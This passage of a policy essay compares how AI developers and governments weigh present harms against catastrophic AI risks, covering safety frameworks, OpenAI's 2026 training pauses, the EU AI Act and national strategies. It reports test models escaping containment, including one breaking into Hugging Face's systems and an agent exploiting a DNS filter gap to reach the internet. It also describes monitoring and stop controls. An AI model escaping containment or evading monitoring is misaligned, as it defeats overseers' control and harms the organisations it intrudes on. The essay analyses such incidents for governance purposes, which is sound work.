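The first of those intentions became the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Higher levels required tighter security and stronger barriers against misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

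In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, describing version 3.0 as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The new version concentrated on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people have trusted with important work, and AI that automates research. It does not cover problems such as biased answers, romance scams and a user's dependence on a chatbot, which Anthropic addresses through its usage rules and ordinary model training.

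Version 3.0 also dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic could therefore continue development if its leaders considered the risk grave but believed the company was behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. It starts with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a Frontier Safety Roadmap of the company's own plans, and then rules for regular Risk Reports. The safety levels, once the core of the policy, are now in an appendix of notes. Another appendix sets out commitments related to competitors.

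The trigger for safeguards has also changed. Under the first version, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed specific protections. Now much more depends on a Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes what its models can do, how that could lead to disaster, and why its protections are adequate. This lets the company adapt its safeguards to dangers nobody foresaw, but also makes it harder to tell whether the company has broken a promise.

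The reporting rules are stricter than anything in the first version. They cover when a report is due, what Anthropic may redact, how it chooses external reviewers and what access those reviewers get. These rules partly fulfil the company's 2023 plan for independent evaluation.

The research group GovAI welcomed the added transparency in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but noted that the system still relies largely on Anthropic's own reporting. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments a company would not keep, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are sound. A commitment that a company abandons under pressure protects nobody when it is needed, but employees and journalists can hold the company to it while it is in force. Anthropic also revised the policy four times between February and July, so anyone relying on a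 particular clause has to keep checking that it is still there.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's stated priorities are broader than its main rules. In early 2025 it grouped AI's possible failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption, such as growing inequality. It wrote that each could range from present harms to speculative ones, and that it addressed risks according to their impact and how much it could affect them today.

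Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could make an existing route to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create a new route, so it also needs safeguards during development. None of the three categories covers societal disruption.

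OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk passes five tests:

1. **Plausible:** someone can trace how frontier AI would lead to the severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** testers can build evaluations that follow the danger closely.
3. **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale in OpenAI's definition.
4. **Net new:** people could not have done the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
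5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

Some slow harms still pass the last test, because a risk needs to meet only one half of it. Asbestos would pass because doctors cannot cure mesothelioma, even though it is slow to appear. The loss of skill that Budzyń and colleagues suspected in Polish clinics would probably fail, since doctors could retrain. This distinction is sensible for the same reasons that support the lock-in argument.

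It is hard to know in advance which slow harms will become irreparable. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, voters could still reverse most of the early steps. A committee applying the fifth test at any of those steps could reasonably conclude that a remedy existed, and could conclude the same each year until there was no longer a remedy.

The second test is also hard for slow-building risks to meet. An evaluator can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds, but no evaluation of a single model can show how much a government still depends on its citizens. The evidence for that is in tax records and labour markets. A harm like biased hiring also fails the fourth test, because employers discriminated long before 2021. OpenAI's framework is therefore well suited to sudden dangers from one model's abilities, but not to harm that accumulates across many products.

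The framework has produced visible results for the dangers it covers. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had prepared for this checkpoint by defining the threshold before any of its models could meet it.

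### How OpenAI handles persuasion and self-harm

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in 2025, saying it did not fit the new criteria. According to Fortune (2025), the company would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release.

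Mowshowitz objected to this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The old Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He accepted that society has to deal with milder forms of persuasion, but did not see how it could respond to such a model. His objection is strong for the extreme case. Terms of service would offer little protection, because the model could also persuade the people enforcing them.

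OpenAI now has to examine persuasion again, although its own voluntary criteria had excluded it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks that developers should assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its legal obligations, includes sections on both.

Emotional reliance and self-harm belong to a separate system. In its update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed the measures it uses against "non-frontier risks": outside testing, evaluations, usage policies and monitoring after release. That October, it added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. It also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that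 comes to:

800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

The figure counts people who showed such signs, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, and many may have received useful help. But it shows how large a "non-frontier" problem can be. A tiny change in how the model answers these users could affect more people than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The separate system's work includes a community safety report and new protections for teenagers, published on 30 October 2026. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists them among announcements about cyber agents and ways to stop a runaway model. Present harms have no threshold like the one for Astra, however. The Preparedness Framework specifies in advance which capabilities require stronger safeguards before release, but it has no equivalent rule for how many distressed users a model may answer badly.

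### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control future AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date.

In an experiment published that December, the team used a weak model to stand in for humans supervising an AI more capable than they are. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. When the training method encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own answers where the two models disagreed, GPT-4 often performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was a hopeful sign that a strong system can learn what a weak supervisor meant instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes, though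 the method did not work for every task.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after founding it. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work then told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Their account agrees with Leike's public statement.

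Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have become less generous every year. It applied to the computing power secured by July 2023, not to whatever the company acquired later. Suppose a company's computing power triples each year. After three years it has 27 times as much, and a fifth of the original amount is:

0.20 / 27 ≈ 0.7% of the new total

The pledge also did not say how OpenAI would spread the 20% over four years. A pledge this vague is difficult to enforce, particularly when only the company can see how it uses its computers.

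OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams, and its board set up a Safety and Security Committee that month. The company did not publicly commit a share of its computing power to any successor. The new arrangement relies on rules attached to each model instead of one group with its own long-term budget. Such rules are better suited to delaying a release but less likely to protect a researcher whose idea will take four years to become useful.

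### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were expensive decisions that outsiders could at least partly observe. They followed a break-in in early July, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitoring that might have caught it was not running. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

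| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| When | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | 20 September to 1 October |
| Why | The July break-in, and early evidence that Astra might be rated Critical | A model in training reached the public internet |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |

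In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold after the first pause while it tested smaller runs. Many other research jobs also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI said the changes had caused great cost and delay, but gave no figures.

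In the second, smaller incident, an agent was practising web searches on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have live access. It found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent a question to a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to run.

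This time the monitoring worked, flagging the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Staff stopped the job after about two and a half hours. During the pause, OpenAI added two independent barriers against the same kind of escape. On 28 September the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run, though it called full safety cases an aspiration.

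OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the system that resulted. A model passes through three stages, with a safety review before each move:

- **Research:** the model trains without internet access, and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm.
- **Internal deployment:** employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring become more important.
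- **External deployment:** the public uses the model, and OpenAI adds tests by outsiders for its most capable systems and looks for misuse across accounts afterwards.

OpenAI also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. As 日本時事新聞 explains, it cuts the model off at the shared infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. This is an improvement, but it shortens only the last step. In September, most of the delay came between the start of the human check and the decision to stop, so a faster switch will not help much if people still need two hours to decide.

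Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The pauses show that a leading company will delay valuable work for safety, which sceptics had good reason to doubt after Superalignment. They were also short, and each came after a model had escaped its limits. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause, which is hard to accept given the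 break-ins by Claude models that it disclosed between July and September.

### Grades for present harms and existential safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers the most direct comparison between companies because it grades current harms and existential safety separately. Its summer edition covers nine developers.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
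|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

No company scored higher on existential safety than on current harms. On a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, the nine grades for current harms average about 1.3 and those for existential safety 0.4. At first sight, this contradicts the complaint that companies neglect present harms because they are preoccupied with the risk of human extinction.

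However, the grades do not measure effort. A company can reduce toxic answers with existing methods, but nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the same amount of work may earn a much lower grade in existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the index gave companies credit for interpretability research and for monitoring models' written reasoning, yet existential safety was the industry's weakest category.

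Meta got a C- for its safety framework but a D- for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher on current harms than on their safety frameworks. A written policy on severe risks and good protection for today's users evidently do not always go together. Anthropic leads or ties for the lead in every column, so a company with its resources, at least, can work on one kind of harm without neglecting the other.

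The method has several weaknesses. Seven outside reviewers graded 37 indicators, using mostly public documents and a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. A company will therefore score badly if it does good work but publishes little, and may score too well if it writes excellent reports. Only four of the indicators concern existential safety. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, although it did not assign the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly treats the scores as a guide to how companies govern themselves, not as proof of how safely a model behaves in use. The scores also came out by 7 July, too early to reflect OpenAI's pauses or what companies later disclosed about break-ins.

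### The missing figures on staff and spending

No public, comparable figures show how much any leading AI company spends on safety, how many people it employs to work on it, or how it divides its safety budget and staff between present harms and future severe risks. The few numbers that exist are partial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had once worked on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. His estimate covers only one kind of safety work and is more than two years old.

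In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20% applies only to the monitored work. If that work used 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring would add 6% of the original total. The estimate therefore has little in common with the Superalignment pledge, although both figures are 20%. It also covers only one safeguard and leaves out salaries, outside testing and all of OpenAI's spending on protecting teenagers or preventing fraud.

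A published total would still depend on what the company counted. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people often disputed whether training on human feedback was "really" safety research, since it also made models more valuable, but Anthropic thought it was. A company that counted such training could report a much larger safety budget than one that did the same work but left it out. To make the figures useful, companies would have to separate work they would do anyway to sell the product from work that makes it slower, more expensive or later to market.

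### What customers, courts and competitors reward

Customers mainly reward work that benefits them within the life of a product. A bank can change suppliers if a model leaks client data or ignores instructions, but it has much less reason to pay extra for research on systems that may arrive in ten years. Some safety work, however, helps with both current products and future systems. A customer who gives an agent the company's passwords wants to know that it will stay within its limits, so the 2026 break-ins gave developers a commercial reason to study a problem that safety researchers had long expected.

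Lawsuits also push companies to focus on present harms, because a court needs an injured person and a product to examine. Character.AI restricted teenagers' access after families sued. Some people want to extend this pressure with strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Kahn (2026) warned in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push developers to compete with their own customers.

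Strict liability has a further limit when the possible damage is greater than everything the company owns. Here is an example with invented numbers for a developer worth $10 billion:

| | Chatbot injuries | Catastrophic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 50% | 1% |
| Damage if it happens | $200 million | $1 trillion |
| Expected damage to society | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Most the company can pay | $200 million | $10 billion |
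| Expected cost to the company | $100 million | $100 million |

The accident is a hundred times worse for society on average, but both risks cost the company the same. Its owners would therefore have no more financial reason to prevent the accident than the injuries. Raising the damages would not help, because the company would have no money left to pay them.

Competition pushes AI companies to move faster, and their own rules now allow for this. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If every developer has a similar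 clause, the least careful one can give all the others grounds to lower their standards.

A joint slowdown would remove some of that pressure, and by August the frontier companies had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Axios described "pacing" as a milder word the companies had settled on, and they were all still developing stronger models. Anthropic's change of policy in February shows why a letter may not be enough. The company gave up a specific promise to pause on its own, while its competitors kept building.

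AI companies have the least incentive to address risks that build slowly. Society's growing dependence on AI does not make a customer leave, and no single plaintiff can show that one chatbot weakened a country's politics. A company that spent heavily to prevent such harm would bear the whole cost, while its competitors' products could go on causing the harm.

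## How governments divide their effort

A government can require every AI developer to take the same precaution, so that none gains by skipping it. It can also protect people who are not the developer's customers, such as a job applicant whom a hiring program rejects. But ministers have to decide which rules to write first, and regulators which to enforce first. The European Union's AI Act is a useful example of these choices because it covers both biased hiring software and loss of control over advanced AI.

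### What the AI Act requires

The Act has three main sets of rules:

- **Bans:** nobody may sell or use certain kinds of AI, including systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or unfairly score them. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide.
- **High-risk uses:** companies may sell AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but they must control risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Similar duties cover AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices.
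- **General-purpose models:** developers of models that can do many different tasks must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples of systemic risks: chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Some of these are severe future risks, but manipulation and rights violations already happen.

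The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* limits systemic risks to those that come from a model's high-impact capabilities. A small hiring program would not qualify, but the EU AI Act covers it as a high-risk use. Covering both avoids the main gap in laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute.

### Which rules came first

| Date | What starts | Kind of harm |
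|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans | Present |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without enforcement | Present and future |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; chatbots must identify themselves and deepfakes need labels | Present and future |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Present |
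| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, originally due in August 2026 | Mostly present |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 | Mostly present |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order developers to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

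The December bans target "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. They come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act adopted in July. Developers may not sell an app made for this purpose. They also may not sell a general image generator without reasonable precautions if they could foresee this use. Users may not set out to make such images. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for neglecting a systemic risk.

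The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for products by 12. Some systems will remain exempt after the deadline. For example, a company that lawfully puts a hiring program on the market before then can generally keep selling it to private employers without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to release such programs in November 2027, just before the deadline, and avoid significant changes afterwards.

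The European Parliament and Council gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies need to comply were late, the national authorities that would supervise companies were also late in being set up, and keeping the original date would have raised costs. The Commission had proposed a flexible start date that depended on it confirming that standards and other tools were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Parliament and the member states rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the standards may still not be ready by then.

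The resulting order favours harms that could be enormous or are easy to picture. The Act's duties to protect job applicants from biased programs do not apply until December 2027. Discrimination law still protects these applicants, and the amendment lets more companies use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. But applicants have to suspect discrimination before they can rely on that law, whereas the postponed duties would make developers look for it before anyone complained.

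This timetable is weak evidence for the distraction hypothesis. The AI Office can question a small number of large developers from Brussels, while the high-risk rules require supervisors in 27 countries and standards for products ranging from CV filters to medical devices. The high-risk rules would probably have been harder to start on time even if nobody had worried about loss of control. The AI Office may still have had to choose between writing guidance for employers and preparing to supervise frontier models, but officials did not give that as a reason for the delay.

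### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

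Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report recounted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described questions about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

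In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question concerns a danger that may grow with the next generation of models.

Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the Commission's more cautious account on 6 December, which was that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

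The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development, and the break-ins happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes a test as one its developer has put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to that of a virus from a laboratory.

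Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. That wording helps the Commission, but a company can reply that the duty does not yet apply to a model it has never put on the market.

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer can count as having put a model on the market by building it into a system of its own. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so the Act may apply to an unreleased model that employees use for real work, even if it does not apply to one still being tested.

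The official's interpretation would let the Commission act only after an escape had affected the EU, which is late for a danger with little warning time. A clear duty to contain models during development would let the AI Office order a company to repair a weak barrier before a model escaped. It would also mean inspecting private research, which the exemption was meant to protect.

### Britain's change from safety to security

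Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its original plans covered dangerous capabilities, loss of control, and AI's effects on society, such as bias. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. It also gained a team, shared with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Its research agenda, published later that year, still included AI systems that might escape human control and how AI influences people's beliefs and behaviour.

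Britain kept working on harms that involve criminals, hostile states or uncontrolled systems. Some of these, such as fraud and child abuse, are already happening, so it did not simply exchange present harms for future ones. It dropped bias, which usually comes from the ordinary business of lawful organisations, such as an employer using biased software.

Kyle presented the change as a logical next step that would protect citizens from people who would use AI against the country's institutions. Ministers also argued that greater public confidence in AI would help it spread and the economy grow. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been its focus from the start.

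The case for this specialisation is reasonable. The institute is a research body, so it could not have punished a discriminatory employer, and Britain's equality law and data-protection regulator remained in place. Its recent cyber tests also needed the expertise that ministers wanted it to build. But few public bodies anywhere have comparable access to unreleased models. If a frontier model treats people differently because of their race, the officials best placed to discover this before its release now have little reason to check.

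### American and Chinese statements and rules

President Donald Trump's statements in autumn 2026 were mostly about future severe risks, but they were inconsistent. In September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These statements do not bind developers, and the binding steps taken that autumn had other aims. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)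 describes a rule that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule may slow Chinese developers, but it does not make any American model safer. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating several AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that in October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents.

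Chinese statements about AI express more alarm than before. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). However, the essay has no legal force, and the agency has so far announced only plans. China's existing rules deal more with present harms and control of information, such as the requirement since September 2025 that companies label AI-generated content. Diplomacy has also produced few binding commitments. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in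 Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

### Countries that mostly import AI

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied how African governments deal with this position. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They distinguished between two kinds of safety:

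- **Proximate safety** concerns fairly manageable risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime.
- **Structural safety** concerns longer-term risks as AI becomes more capable, such as the concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight and systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

Every strategy presented AI as a way to develop the economy and modernise public services. Attention to safety varied much more. Iluobe and Selvan rated it high in two national strategies, Nigeria's and Morocco's, intermediate in five and low in six. Governments that discussed safety concentrated on near-term risks. Some countries had direct experience of these risks. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped to increase ethnic tensions.

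These ratings depend on judgement, and the categories are hard to keep apart. For example, Kenya's strategy names the power of technology platforms as a problem, which sounds like a structural risk. Strategies can also differ from what leaders emphasise. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but the government's public statements scored low. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that their material shows how governments present AI, not what they do in practice.

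One explanation for the neglect of safety is that a government short of clinics and electricity treats it as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan consider this incomplete, because disinformation and job losses have already reached Africa and dependence on foreign technology is growing now. This is a good reply for proximate risks, but they also offer another explanation for the neglect of structural risks, which is that a national parliament cannot govern them alone. Zambia would have little influence over a company in California even if it spent its entire AI budget on the dangers of frontier models, but it has far more say in whether its own ministries come to depend on a single foreign supplier.

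International agreements could give such countries more influence. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, warned that without a global consensus, countries that produce AI will benefit most, and poorer countries will have to live under rules that others designed.

In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) proposed a list of AI risks suited to India. Most of them work at Ashoka University, and their proposal is not government policy. They count a problem as an AI safety risk only if it comes from a flaw in a system's design, and they suggest testing this by asking whether a new version of the system could conceivably fix it.

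This leaves out autonomous weapons used deliberately in war, because those weapons work as their designers intended. It also leaves out lost jobs, digital addiction and the decline of people's thinking skills, because nobody can solve these by improving one system. Aggarwal and colleagues still say the excluded social effects include "some of the most existential threats posed by AI". The first version covers only education and lending, so catastrophic risks fall outside it in practice.

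Their other reasons come from Indian conditions. They want policy to rest on what AI verifiably does today, and point out that foreign lists overlook caste bias. They count a missed benefit as a risk. If a farming tool helps large landowners but not smallholders with poor internet, it has failed in its public purpose. They also want India to track its reliance on foreign suppliers for identity and payment systems, although that danger could build up slowly.

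Checking whether a system works as intended is a practical test for someone reviewing a loan program. But a government that relied on this test alone would miss harm from systems that pass it. For example, a chatbot that gives excellent answers could still weaken students' ability to think for themselves, and improving its answers might weaken that ability further.

### What drives the choice

Elections encourage ministers to prefer results that voters will see before the next vote. A 1% yearly chance of disaster comes to only about 4% over a four-year term, so a government that pays to reduce it leaves most of the benefit to its successors. This matters less if the AI companies' own staff are right that the danger is only a few years away, but voters would have to believe them. Surveys suggested that concern about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress in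 November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, but voters who object to a nearby data centre do not necessarily want research on superintelligence.

Laws are easier to pass when the victims are visible. An EU amendment delayed protection from biased hiring software, but its ban on nudification apps took effect less than five months after adoption. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself knows what happened and can tell a legislator, whereas a rejected job applicant seldom knows that a program was biased, and the victims of a future disaster cannot testify yet.

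Lobbying affects policy on both kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council cited businesses' experience when they weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Complaints about the cost of compliance probably helped delay the high-risk rules, although the standards really were late. Campaigners worried about severe risks lobby too. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several organisations and researchers, including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the rules on frontier models fully, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the same side.

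Governments also tend to work on the risks their staff know how to examine. A country with few specialists who can test AI models will find it easier to publish a strategy than to check a model. Britain hired people who could test models for dangerous abilities, so it was able to detect a rapid advance in cyberattacks. The open letter to EU leaders pointed out that the most demanding duties for frontier models rely on developers' reports about themselves, and asked for officials who could verify those reports.

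Recent incidents can change priorities within weeks. After the summer's break-ins, the AI Office could ask two companies about specific failures, and few politicians would have defended doing nothing. Slow-building risks rarely prompt action in this way, so officials would have to schedule their own checks on whether a country has become too dependent on foreign AI. The AI Act already requires regular reviews of its list of bans, and legislators could require similar reviews of how well schools, hospitals and ministries can still work without AI.
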